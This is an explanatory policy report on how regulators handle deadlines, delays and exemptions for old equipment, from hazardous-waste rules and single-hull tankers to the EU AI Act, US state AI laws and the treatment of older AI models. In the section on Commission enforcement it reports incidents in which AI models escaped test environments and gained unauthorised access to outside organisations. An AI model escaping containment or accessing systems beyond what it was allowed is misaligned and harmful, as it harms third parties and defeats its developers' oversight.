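The EPA issued the last scheduled standards on 8 May 1990, the day of the ban (EPA, 1990). It had finished the standards for solvents and dioxins a day before their own, earlier ban. But in August 1988 it set standards for only some of the first third of scheduled wastes, so the milder restrictions applied to the others. The EPA acknowledges in *Historical Information about the Hazardous Waste Land Disposal Restrictions (LDR) Program* that it missed the six-month deadlines for wastes listed after 1984.

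The comparison is useful because the agency, the law and the kind of work were the same, but it probably overstates the effect of the ban. The EPA had more than five years for the scheduled wastes and only six months for each new one, and staff rushing to finish before the ban took effect had less time for other work.

A hammer clause works partly by changing what industry wants. The EPA estimated that companies would spend $350 million to $440 million a year to comply with the final set of standards. Suppose compliance cost $400 million a year and a complete ban would have cost $2 billion a year. A year's delay would have saved companies $400 million without a hammer clause but cost them an extra $1.6 billion with one, so they had good reason to help the EPA finish.

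Lipton (2026) argues in *Statutory Hammers* that the same logic discourages lawsuits, because a company that gets a rule struck down is left with the harsher default. The Dodd-Frank Act gave a new consumer finance agency 18 months to write mortgage rules, after which strict requirements in the law itself would take effect. Lenders supplied detailed evidence, the agency adjusted its limits on fees for small loans, and nobody sued. Lenders later asked the Supreme Court to preserve the rules.

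Lipton contrasts this with the same law's limit on the fees that shops pay on debit card purchases, which had no default. The Federal Reserve proposed a cap of 12 cents per payment but settled on 21 cents plus a small percentage, perhaps because it feared a challenge from banks. However, the challenge came from merchants, who hoped for a lower cap even though they risked ending up with none. A court struck down the cap in 2025, and the case is on appeal. The theory predicts that merchants would have been the more cautious side, so this is weaker support than the mortgage case.

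### Taking a late regulator to court

People harmed by a late rule can also ask a court to order the agency to finish it. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* explains that this works only if the law requires the agency to act. In one case, a court refused to order a plan to protect river herring because under the law the government "may" write one. If the law sets a firm deadline, some courts order the agency to act as soon as it misses the date. Others first consider the length of the delay and the agency's other priorities. A court can tell the agency when to issue a rule but not what to put in it.

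The Environmental Defense Fund sued the EPA over the newly listed wastes, and the agency agreed to a court-enforceable schedule in a settlement. The suit got the EPA to act, but much later than Congress had intended. The agency issued four sets of rules between 1991 and 1998, partly in response to a second lawsuit.

In Atherley's count, the EPA met a larger share of its court-set deadlines than of those set by Congress. The threat of contempt of court may be one reason. Another may be that court-set deadlines are more realistic, because an agency that settles a case helps choose the date.

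### Retiring old tankers one at a time

Hammer clauses and lawsuits can make a regulator write a rule, but an old ship or power plant may still be exempt from it. After the *Exxon Valdez* spilled 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which required tankers in US waters to have a double hull so that oil would stay inside if a collision pierced the outer layer. Most of the larger existing single-hull tankers had to stop carrying oil in those waters on dates between 1995 and 2015.

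Older and larger ships generally had earlier deadlines. In the examples in GAO's *Maritime Industry* (2000), a 30,000-ton ship built in 1974 had until January 1999, one of the same size built in 1980 had until 2003, and a 5,000-ton ship built in 1979 had until 2005. Ships that already had double sides or a double bottom got up to five more years.

Owners soon found they could postpone a ship's deadline by reducing its tonnage. The tonnage used in the schedule measured a ship's internal volume and excluded tanks that held only ballast water. One owner turned some of a ship's cargo tanks into a ballast tank, which cut its tonnage from 35,589 to 29,910 and moved its deadline from 1998 to 2001. In all, 17 vessels gained between one and 12 years by reducing their tonnage, though some owners had other reasons for the change, such as getting into ports that did not admit larger ships.

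Congress closed this route in 1997, apart from a waiver that only one vessel received. Two years later it barred the Coast Guard from spending money on granting extensions. The Coast Guard's *Oil Pollution Act of 1990 Phase-out Requirements for Single Hull Tank Vessels* (2000) confirmed that adding only double sides or only a double bottom would not extend an old ship's deadline. The final deadline remained 1 January 2015.

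The schedule was easy to enforce. Inspectors wrote each ship's date on its certificate and checked the ship at least once a year. The Coast Guard could stop one tanker without disrupting the oil supply, particularly since the industry had more ships than it needed. By 2000 the Coast Guard had found no tankers carrying oil past their dates. Los Angeles spread out its retrofit orders for apartment buildings in a similar way.

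The law made an exception for the largest tankers, which could unload at an offshore port or transfer oil to smaller ships at sea until 2015. The National Research Council's *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998) found that this exemption, together with international rules that let some ships operate until they were 30 years old, had "virtually nullified" the age limit for many of these tankers.

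A gradual phase-out also leaves old equipment in use for years. In 2004 the single-hull tanker *Athos I* hit a submerged anchor in the Delaware River and spilled more than 263,000 gallons of oil, according to NOAA, the US ocean agency.

### Making a late firm pay

In the 1973 car emissions case, the D.C. Circuit saw no workable way to stop a carmaker that missed the deadline from gaining an advantage over a rival that had prepared. Four years later, Congress created the noncompliance penalty (which the EPA calls a "nonconformance penalty") to do this for heavy truck and bus engines. A manufacturer whose engine misses a new standard can still sell it if its emissions are below an upper limit and the manufacturer pays a fee. By law, the fee must increase with the excess emissions, rise over time, and leave firms that complied at no disadvantage.

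In 2012 Navistar needed the penalty. Under its old name, International Harvester, it had been one of the companies in the 1973 case. The EPA had ordered a 95 percent cut in nitrogen oxides from heavy engines by 2010. Other manufacturers treated the exhaust with a catalyst, but Navistar tried to meet the limit by recirculating exhaust gas through the engine. When that fell short, it used emission credits saved from earlier years. According to the D.C. Circuit (2013), the company told the EPA in late 2011 that it would not have enough credits for its 2012 engines.

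The figures in the EPA's *Nonconformance Penalties for On-Highway Heavy-Duty Diesel Engines* (2012) imply roughly this fee for each 2012 engine:

*fee = $3,775 × (emissions − 0.20) / 0.30.*

The emissions standard was 0.20 grams per horsepower-hour, with an upper limit of 0.50. Navistar paid a penalty of $3,775 for an engine at the upper limit and about $1,259 for one at 0.30. The maximum penalty could pass $5,000 by 2015.

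Setting the right fee is difficult. The EPA first proposed a maximum of $1,919, then nearly doubled it after receiving new information on the prices of fuel and exhaust fluid. If Navistar was saving $3,775 on each engine, the first figure would have left it $1,856 per engine better off than its rivals. Transport Topics' *EPA Raises Navistar Fines* reported Volvo's complaint that even the final fee did not create a level playing field.

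Rivals also won two lawsuits against the rule. The court struck down an interim version in June 2012 because the EPA had not asked for public comment first, according to Justia's *Mack Trucks, Inc., et al. v. EPA* (2012). It later struck down the final version for inadequate notice, according to Justia's *Daimler Trucks North America LLC, et al. v. EPA* (2013). By then Navistar's circumstances had changed, and the EPA's lawyer said that losing the rule would do no harm.

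Navistar had announced before the final rule that it would switch to catalysts and sell compliant engines from 2013. How much the fee influenced this decision is unclear, because Navistar had also run out of credits and its chosen technology had not worked. But the standard stayed in force, and Navistar did not have to leave the market. The EPA also points out that it can set stricter standards when it knows they won't put the slowest manufacturer out of business.

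### Paying owners without exempting them

In 1990, Congress took a different approach to old power plants that were exempt from New Source Review. It set a national cap on sulphur dioxide emissions from power plants, which covered the largest and dirtiest plants from 1995 and most others from 2000, whether or not they were exempt. Each plant needed one allowance for every ton it emitted, and owners could buy and sell allowances. The government gave most of the allowances to existing plants for free, based largely on how much fuel they had burned.

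Suppose an old plant emits 10,000 tons a year and allowances sell for $200 each. Leaving aside the cost of pollution controls, its owner's position each year would be:

| Owner's choice | Plant is exempt | Cap, with 6,000 free allowances | Cap, with no free allowances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep emitting 10,000 tons | $0 | Pays $0.8 million | Pays $2 million |
| Cut emissions to 5,000 tons | $0 | Earns $0.2 million | Pays $1 million |
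| Close the plant | $0 | Earns $1.2 million | $0 |

Under either version of the cap, the owner is $2 million better off closing the plant than continuing to emit 10,000 tons. Free allowances make the owner richer without weakening the incentive to cut pollution, because the owner can sell any the plant doesn't use and keeps them if the plant closes. An exemption, by contrast, is worth something only while the old plant runs. Kaplow preferred compensation to exemptions for much the same reason.

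Trading also reduces the need for extensions. A company whose scrubber is a year late can buy allowances in the meantime, so the government does not have to postpone the rule for everyone. But new plants still had to meet stricter standards, so the cap did not remove all the bias towards old ones.

Schmalensee and Stavins (2012) conclude in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* that the system performed well, though they credit earlier railway deregulation with much of its cost-effectiveness. The market later collapsed after court decisions and new regulations, so a company that had cut its emissions early to sell allowances could still lose out.

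### How did the railways finally finish?

Positive train control automatically slows or stops a train to prevent collisions and derailments. A 2008 law required American railways to have it running on certain lines by the end of 2015. Railway Age's *100% PTC* explains that Congress then moved the deadline to the end of 2018 and let railways apply for two more years. Almost all of the 42 railways subject to the requirement in 2018 got this second extension, according to GAO's *Positive Train Control* (2020).

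This time the deadline held. By late September 2020 the railways had about 223 miles of route left to activate (Federal Railroad Administration, 2020). On 29 December, two days before the deadline, the Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced that the system was running on all 57,536 required miles.

Railways had to qualify for the second extension. By the end of 2018, a commuter railway had to have installed all the equipment, obtained its radio frequencies, trained its staff and started testing, according to ExpertClick's *December 2020 is the Deadline for Full PTC Implementation* (2019). The regulator could accept a substitute for some of the testing.

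These milestones reduced what a railway could gain from further delay. Suppose the whole system costs $100 million and a railway must spend $80 million by 2018. At 5 percent interest, delaying the whole project for a year saves $5 million, but delaying the last $20 million saves only $1 million. European device makers, by contrast, only had to apply for certification and sign an agreement to get their 2023 extension, so most of their spending was still to come.

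Railways also reported their progress every quarter, and the regulator published it, which made it easier to see who was behind while there was still time to act. In late 2018 GAO questioned whether passenger railways and the regulator were ready to finish by 2020, and in April 2020 it reported that several railways still faced tight schedules.

But the railways might have finished by 2020 without the milestones and reports. The government had awarded more than $470 million in grants since 2017, according to Mass Transit's *All railroads make PTC statutory deadline*, and the railways had five more years than Congress originally gave them. California also attached conditions to its hospital extensions, but still granted several more.

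Train control, tankers and hazardous waste are well known partly because the work eventually got done, so these cases can't show how often such designs succeed. That would require a list of all the laws that used each design, including the failures. Even with that list, it would be hard to separate the effect of the design from that of political support, because Congress may use strict deadlines mainly when support for a rule is unusually strong. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill, for example, the deadlines in a simpler law might also have held.

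### What do rigid deadlines cost?

A regulator that must finish by a fixed date may write a worse rule. The Congressional Research Service finds that hammer clauses, which impose a default if an agency misses its deadline, are fairly effective at speeding agencies up. But it cites a case study in which the agency neglected other duties, left decisions to junior staff and arguably had too little time to settle some scientific questions. A milder default can reduce these problems. Under a 1990 law on food labels, the agency's own proposed rules would become final if it missed a two-year deadline. The agency's experts would at least have written the default, but the agency would have had less reason to hurry.

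Firms can waste money too. The National Research Council expected most American-built tankers to reach their retirement dates while they were still worth running. It estimated that replacing the world's roughly 3,000 single-hull tankers with double-hull ones and running them for 20 years would cost about $30 billion more than building and running new single-hull ones. That came to only about 10 cents a barrel, but owners did not know whether they would recover it. Most of the 22 American companies GAO contacted planned to retire their ships and wait before buying replacements. GAO expected there to be enough ships for the next few years but was less sure about later, when New England and Florida, which have no oil pipelines, might have to rely more on imports.

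Congress had also required double hulls before anyone had worked out what a good one needed, and some of the new tankers were poorly designed. Many had cargo tanks that stretched the full width of the ship, with no wall down the middle. The National Research Council calculated that in an accident these ships would spill about twice as much oil on average as double-hull tankers with divided tanks. Some could also become unstable while loading. More than half of the smaller double-hull tankers then in service had this layout, which complied with design rules that regulators had originally written for single hulls.

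## Which AI rules have been postponed, and which took effect on time?

The European Union has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems by 12 to 16 months, but its rules for general-purpose AI models took effect on schedule. In the United States, Colorado delayed its law on AI decisions about people and then replaced it, while California's law on frontier developers took effect on time.

| Rule | Original date | Position in early December 2026 | Who changed it | Reason or context |
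|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: first eight banned practices | February 2025 | Took effect on time | – | – |
| EU: duties on new general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Took effect on time | – | – |
| EU: Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Took effect on time | – | – |
| EU: telling people about chatbots and deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | Took effect on time | – | – |
| EU: marking AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | Took effect on 2 December 2026 | EU legislators, 2026 | Time to adapt without disrupting the market |
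| EU: stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | EU legislators, 2026 | Late standards and late national authorities |
| EU: high-risk systems in products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | EU legislators, 2026 | The same |
| California: frontier developers (SB 53) | 1 January 2026 | Took effect on time | – | – |
| California: AI content transparency (SB 942) | 1 January 2026 | 2 August 2026 | State legislature, 2025 | Part of a bill that also widened the law |
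| Colorado: AI decisions about people | 1 February 2026 | 1 January 2027, under a new law | State legislature, 2025 and 2026 | Time to rewrite the law |
| New York: frontier developers (RAISE Act) | 90 days after signing | 1 January 2027 | Governor and legislature | Part of a deal that also changed the law's content |
| South Korea: AI Basic Act | 22 January 2026 | Took effect on time, with no fines for at least a year | Government | Time for companies to prepare |

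### Why did Europe stop the clock?

Under the EU AI Act, high-risk systems are those that could seriously harm people's health, safety or rights. Examples on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets a loan. Other high-risk systems are safety components of products, for example in robot-assisted surgery.

The Act sets general requirements for these systems, such as accuracy and robustness. Technical standards are meant to turn these requirements into specific tests, and a company that follows an approved standard is presumed to comply. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies to finish them by April 2025, but they did not. Many member states were also late in appointing authorities to enforce the rules, and the Commission missed its own February 2026 deadline for guidance on which systems count as high-risk.

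In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked the Commission to postpone the rules for both general-purpose models and high-risk systems by two years. A Commission spokesman ruled this out, but that November the Commission proposed a delay for high-risk systems in what became the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). In its preamble, the Parliament and Council attribute the delay to the late arrival of standards and authorities, and argue that keeping the old date would have made compliance much more expensive.

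### Should the date have depended on the standards?

The Commission did not originally propose a fixed date. It wanted the rules for stand-alone systems to start six months after it declared that the standards and other support were ready, with a backstop in case they never were:

*start date = the earlier of (declaration + 6 months) and 2 December 2027.*

Under the Commission's version, the rules would have started in July 2027 if the Commission had made the declaration in January 2027, and in December 2027 at the latest. Parliament and the Council kept only the December date, so the rules will start then even if the standards arrive much sooner.

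Still, companies can plan around a fixed date, and it gives them a better reason to want the standards finished. Company experts sit on the committees that write the standards. Slow work there would have gained every company more time under the Commission's version, up to the backstop, but under a fixed date it leaves companies less time to apply the standards. The fixed date resembles a weak hammer clause, since companies may also hope that legislators will move it again.

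### A delay with its own deadline

The delay had to become law before 2 August 2026, when the high-risk rules would otherwise have started to apply without the standards. Negotiators had hoped to agree in late April, but they were still arguing about products already covered by EU safety law (Mondaq, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Parliament adopted the final text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The delay entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline (Lewis Silkin, 2026).

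For about eight months, companies had to decide whether to prepare for a deadline that would probably move. If compliance cost €400,000, delaying it for 16 months at 5 percent interest would save only about €27,000. Waiting could save far more if legislators also changed the rules.

Machinery no longer falls directly under the AI Act's high-risk requirements. The Commission must instead write similar requirements into machinery law, to apply by August 2028. Manufacturers that had already prepared for the AI Act can probably reuse much of their work, but those that waited avoided the risk of doing some of it twice.

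The Omnibus also gave national authorities an extra year, until August 2027, to set up "sandboxes" in which companies can test AI under supervision. Since February 2025 companies had been required to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they only have to take measures to support such knowledge. An unofficial guide, also titled *Digital Omnibus on AI*, is therefore not quite right to claim that nothing already in force was rolled back.

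### What started on time?

The duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, even though the companies had asked for a delay there too. All developers of these models must document them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks and loss of control. (Models already on the market got until August 2027.)

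Guidance was late here as well. A code of practice on how to comply was due in May 2025 but came out on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties began. The EU kept the start date anyway. This was probably easier because the Act scheduled enforcement for a year after the compliance deadline, so a developer that was slightly late did not risk an immediate fine.

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirms that its AI Office also started enforcing the duties on schedule, on 2 August 2026. From the same day, chatbots had to tell users that they were dealing with AI, and new systems had to mark the content they generated in a way that software can detect.

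Systems already on the market had a little longer to start marking their output. The Commission had proposed a deadline of February 2027, but legislators chose 2 December 2026, and the requirement took effect on that date. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, reported that the grace period had ended and that breaches could now bring fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It is too early to know how many companies comply.

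A new ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent took effect on the same day (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). During the negotiations over the delay, Parliament had added this ban to the same law that postponed some other protections.

The marking rule took effect even though the EU had not finished common technical standards for it, according to the Chinese news report *欧盟AI法案内容标记义务12月2日生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (凤凰网, 2026). Missing standards therefore cannot fully explain why the EU postponed the high-risk rules. One difference is that companies had another guide to marking, a code of practice that more than 180 organisations had signed by August. The high-risk rules also require much more of each system and apply to many companies that don't specialise in AI.

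### Was the delay prudent?

The best argument for the delay is that without it, companies would have had to guess what the rules required, and authorities in different countries might have judged the same system differently. Some countries had no working authority. Poland's, for instance, began operating only on 28 October 2026, 凤凰网 reported. The delay also left most of the requirements unchanged. Lewis Silkin advised clients not to put off preparing, because documentation and risk management take a long time to build.

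But the standards are optional, and a company can show in other ways that it meets the law. Among stand-alone systems, only biometric ones, such as those that identify people by their faces, may need an outside reviewer. Keeping the 2026 date would have been expensive and confusing, but it would not have removed products from the market on the scale that Europe feared with medical devices.

Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU "only bought (itself) more time". Raposo thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". If Raposo is right, companies will face much the same problem in December 2027. People who think the requirements are about right object instead that job applicants and borrowers must wait another 16 months for protection. The delay also lets more systems reach the market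 early enough to qualify for the exemption for existing systems.

Both sides might have preferred a smaller set of duties in 2026 to the full set later. For example, legislators could have started with record-keeping, which depends less on technical standards than accuracy testing does. Kaplow argued that a slightly weaker rule now often does more good than a delayed one.

An AI company also gets the extra 16 months even if it has done no work, whereas the later extensions for American railways and European device makers came with conditions. There is also no penalty if the support is late again. The Omnibus requires the Commission to have it ready "in due time", but a voluntary template for monitoring systems after their release is not due until September 2027, three months before the rules start. So there was a good case for some delay, but a weaker one for a long delay without conditions.

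### Is the Commission using its new powers?

The Commission can now demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and fine the developers. A lawyer told The Next Web that refusing a request or blocking an evaluation is an offence in itself. The Commission had less leverage before August 2026, and spent months seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos model before the company agreed in June.

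The first test of these powers involves OpenAI and Anthropic. In July, OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three organisations.

By early September the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies, according to MLex (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents about the incidents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

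On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, these could open in December or be delayed until January. The Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

### Does the Act cover a test that goes wrong?

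The Act exempts research, testing and development that takes place before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover the two incidents, since both happened during tests. This argument looks particularly strong for OpenAI, because its models were unreleased.

However, the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Neither company intended to test its model on outsiders, but the models attacked real systems. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on AI risks, told MLex that the Act cannot create a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves a controlled environment.

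The Commission told MLex that using a model internally might count as placing it on the market, in which case the exemption would not apply. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could amount to a failure to assess risks during internal research.

Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, did not think a case-by-case approach gave companies enough legal certainty. He said the Act needs updating if the exemption covers such incidents. The exemption clearly covers an ordinary experiment that stays inside a closed environment, but it is much less clear whether it covers one that escapes. A formal investigation could therefore be useful even if the companies win.

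Even a clear answer might not lead to strong enforcement. Article 93 of the Act lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine one that refuses. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer, therefore understated the AI Office's powers when he told MLex that it can impose fines but cannot restrict models from the European market. But the unit responsible had only 36 people in July, according to The Next Web. President Trump had also threatened the EU with tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion under a different law, so a large fine on an American AI company could be costly for Europe too.

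### How did Colorado's law change?

Colorado's 2024 AI Act was meant to prevent discrimination by AI systems that help make important decisions, such as who gets a job or a loan. It put duties on the developers of these systems and the organisations using them. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and asked legislators to improve it before it was due to take effect in February 2026.

Colorado's legislators could not agree on how to change the state's AI law, so in August 2025 they postponed its start date to 30 June 2026 to give themselves more time. On 14 May 2026, before the law had taken effect, the state repealed it and replaced it with one that starts on 1 January 2027, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026).

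Colorado's case looks a little like the American audit rule for small companies, which regulators postponed until Congress cancelled it. But Colorado has a new law, which PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes as focusing on the results AI systems produce instead of on the technology itself.

The new date could also be postponed. The attorney general held a hearing on the detailed rules on 26 October, about two months before the deadline, and Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology, banking and other business groups complained about how little time they would have. Their complaint is reasonable, since the rules were still unfinished.

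In April 2026, Elon Musk's AI company xAI filed a lawsuit challenging the earlier law. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported in October that enforcement was suspended. If it is still suspended on 1 January, companies will have to comply with a law that the state is not enforcing.

### Which other laws kept their dates?

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, only three months after the governor signed it. It requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. The date was probably easy to keep because the law affects few companies, and most of them had already published safety policies of some kind.

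In 2025 California legislators postponed SB 942 by seven months, to 2 August 2026, when the EU's marking rule was also due to start. SB 942 requires the makers of widely used AI systems to help people identify AI-generated content. In mid-July 2026 AI Law Tracker still listed 2 August as the law's start date.

New York's RAISE Act covers much the same companies as SB 53. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have taken effect 90 days after the governor signed it. Before signing it that December, she agreed changes with legislators, including a start date of 1 January 2027. Frontier-model rules have tended to start on time, so the Act is an exception, though companies had little chance to rely on the earlier date. Connecticut's AI law began to apply on 1 October 2026, and employers there must now disclose whether AI played a part in mass layoffs.

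South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on schedule on 22 January 2026, a year after the government published it, but the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. This grace period reduced the advantage that firms that prepared on time had over rivals that didn't. But the maximum fine is only 30 million won, or about $20,000, so the grace period makes little difference to a large AI developer.

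### Can Washington override the states?

A federal law that overrides state AI laws could cancel all these American dates. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December President Trump signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatening to withhold some of their broadband funding.

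An executive order cannot repeal a state law. The administration cancelled California's electric-car rules more easily because California needed a federal waiver for them, which Congress could revoke. States don't need a waiver to regulate AI, so the federal government has to pass its own law or win in court to override their rules.

In July 2026 the administration made another proposal, which named Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination" as an example of the problem, although Colorado had already repealed that law (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). The federal campaign was still going on in late November, when *AI Regulation in 2026* (Niparko, 2026) described Washington as "taking aim" at the states.

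Even an unsuccessful campaign can affect what companies do. A developer that expects Congress to override New York's law has less reason to prepare for 1 January, much as European companies had less reason to prepare for August 2026 once the Commission had proposed a delay. The European companies got their delay six days before the deadline, but a developer in New York can't be sure that Congress will override the law.

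## Which AI models count as old, and what turns one into a new model?

In the EU, a general-purpose AI model counts as old if its developer put it on the market before 2 August 2025, and the developer can continue training it without turning it into a new one. California and New York have no separate category for old models. Most duties in their laws also cover a developer's existing models, but the developer must publish a report only when it releases a new or "substantially modified" model.

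### What does Article 111 exempt?

The EU AI Act's *Article 111* deals with AI that was already on the market when the rules for it began. Since the July 2026 amendment, it has treated the main groups as follows:

| Already on the market | Before | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Must comply by 2 August 2027 |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 | Exempt until their design changes significantly |
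| High-risk systems in products | 2 August 2028 | The same |
| High-risk systems meant for public authorities | The same dates as other high-risk systems | Must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| Parts of the EU's own large IT systems, such as its visa database | 2 August 2027 | Must comply by 31 December 2030 |
| Systems that generate text, images, audio or video | 2 August 2026 | Had to start marking their output by 2 December 2026 |

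General-purpose models have a grace period that ends in August 2027, but most high-risk systems have an exemption that could last indefinitely. For example, a bank that buys a credit-scoring system in 2027 could still be using it in 2047 without anyone having checked it against the Act's accuracy requirements.

The exemption also covers copies that the company has not yet sold. According to the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, a company that lawfully sells one copy before the cut-off date can keep selling identical copies without meeting new requirements. By contrast, the owner of an exempt power plant could not build a second one on the same terms, and truck buyers who wanted to avoid the 2007 emission standards had to buy every truck early.

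A significant change to the design ends the exemption and brings the system under the full rules. Companies update most software often, so many of these exemptions may be short. But a company could put off a useful improvement to keep its exemption, a risk that Detroit Edison's trouble with its turbine blades showed for power plants. It is still unclear how large a change has to be to end the exemption. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, published in June 2026 by the Brussels think tank CERRE, notes that the EU's AI Office was still writing guidelines on what counts as a "substantial modification" of a high-risk system.

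The amendment also replaced the fixed cut-off date for high-risk systems, 2 August 2026, with the date on which the high-risk rules start to apply. When legislators postponed those rules, they therefore also widened the exemption. The cut-off is now 16 months later for stand-alone systems and two years later for systems in products. Another postponement would widen the exemption again automatically.

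No exemption covers the practices that the Act bans outright. The European Commission confirms on its help page that those bans apply to all AI systems, whatever their age. (The same page gives public authorities until 31 December 2030, but the date in the Act is 2 August.)

### Which models are on each side of the line?

Well-known models released before August 2025 include OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Meta's Llama 3.1. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August and OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, a few days too late to count as old. The law firm DLA Piper points out that a model that was nearly ready on 2 August does not count either. The relevant date is the model's first release in the EU, which may be later than its release elsewhere.

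There is no official list of old models. In July 2025, The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that the research group Epoch AI had found at least 201 models above the computing threshold the Commission uses to identify general-purpose models, and another 126 that might be above it. Some of these may never have been on the EU market, so the number of old models could be lower.

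A model released after the cut-off date may still count as old. Claude Opus 4.1 came out after that date, but if Anthropic made it by further training Claude Opus 4, which is an old model, the Commission would probably consider them the same model.

### When does more training make a new model?

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) define a model broadly. A model's life begins with its large pre-training run, which builds its general abilities. Any later work on the model by the developer or on its behalf counts as part of the same model, even after release. The grace period covers the model's whole life.

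The Commission's draft was stricter than the final text. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two, concludes that under the final text the developer's own later training never creates a new model, no matter how much computing power it adds.

This definition makes the rules stricter for models released after the cut-off date and looser for older ones. Developers of the newer models have to keep the documentation up to date and keep assessing risks through every update. But a developer could double the computing power behind a model released in July 2025 during 2026 and still have until August 2027 to comply, while a rival that trained a new model from scratch had to comply on release.

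A court might not accept this. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act. The Act's preamble mentions models that are "modified or fine-tuned into new models", and that phrase is not limited to changes by other companies. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, and the grace period has only eight months left, so a ruling may come too late to matter.

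A stricter test applies when another company modifies the model. That company becomes the provider, the Act's term for whoever is responsible for a model, if the modification significantly changes what the model can do or how risky it is. The Commission's rough guide is that this happens when

*computing power used for the modification > ⅓ × computing power used to train the original.*

The threshold depends on the size of the original because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more computing power. In 2025 the Commission thought few modifications would reach the threshold, but expected the number to grow.

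Developers often keep secret how much computation they used to train a model, which can leave companies that modify the model with a stricter limit. If a modifier can neither learn the figure nor estimate it, its limit is a third of a fixed amount instead. The fixed amount is 10²⁵ operations if the original is one of the most advanced models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk", and 10²³ if it is not. For example, if the original took 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, a company that knows this can use up to 4 × 10²⁵ before it becomes a provider, while one that has to rely on the fixed amount can use only about 3.3 × 10²⁴, a twelfth as much.

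Computing power is also an imperfect measure of change. DLA Piper has seen organisations quickly change what a downloadable model can do by fine-tuning it with a fairly small dataset and far less than a third of the original computing power. The Commission calls the one-third test "indicative", so a company below the threshold could still become a provider if it changed the model enough. But a company that relies on the test may never check whether its changes were large enough.

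### What does a modifier have to do?

According to DLA Piper, a company that becomes a provider in this way gets no grace period, even if it started from an old model. Its duties cover only its own modification, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, so it documents the changes and the new training data. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies one of the most advanced models must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce large-scale risks.

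Shortly before the guidelines came out, Simmons & Simmons' *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* (2025) argued that the grace period should cover every modified version of an old model, whoever made it. Its best argument was that a retailer can't usefully document its changes to a model whose developer hasn't yet documented the original. That is persuasive for small changes, but the one-third test already spares most companies that make them. The argument is less persuasive for a company that uses a third as much computing power as the original developer, because it can afford to comply and its version may be much riskier than the original.

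The Commission gave the original developer the full benefit of the grace period, even though only that developer could document the original model. Applying the one-third test to developers' own updates too would have been more consistent. It would have exempted routine corrections while bringing the largest updates under the rules.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models has separate rules for updates. A developer that signs the safety chapter must revise its report on a model when a change undermines the original risk assessment. It can also skip outside evaluation for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable earlier one. This exemption resembles the use of predicate devices in medical regulation, and could allow the same gradual drift if developers compared each model only with the last. Developers that don't sign can expect more requests for information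 from the AI Office, including questions about how they have modified their models.

### What if the training data is gone?

Some EU duties, such as summarising the training data, depend on records from before a model's release, which the developer of an old model may not have kept.

Under the guidelines, developers of old models therefore don't have to retrain a model or make it "unlearn" material if this isn't possible for past actions, if some information about the data is missing, or if retrieving that information would be disproportionately hard. Developers must disclose and justify any such case in their copyright policy and data summary.

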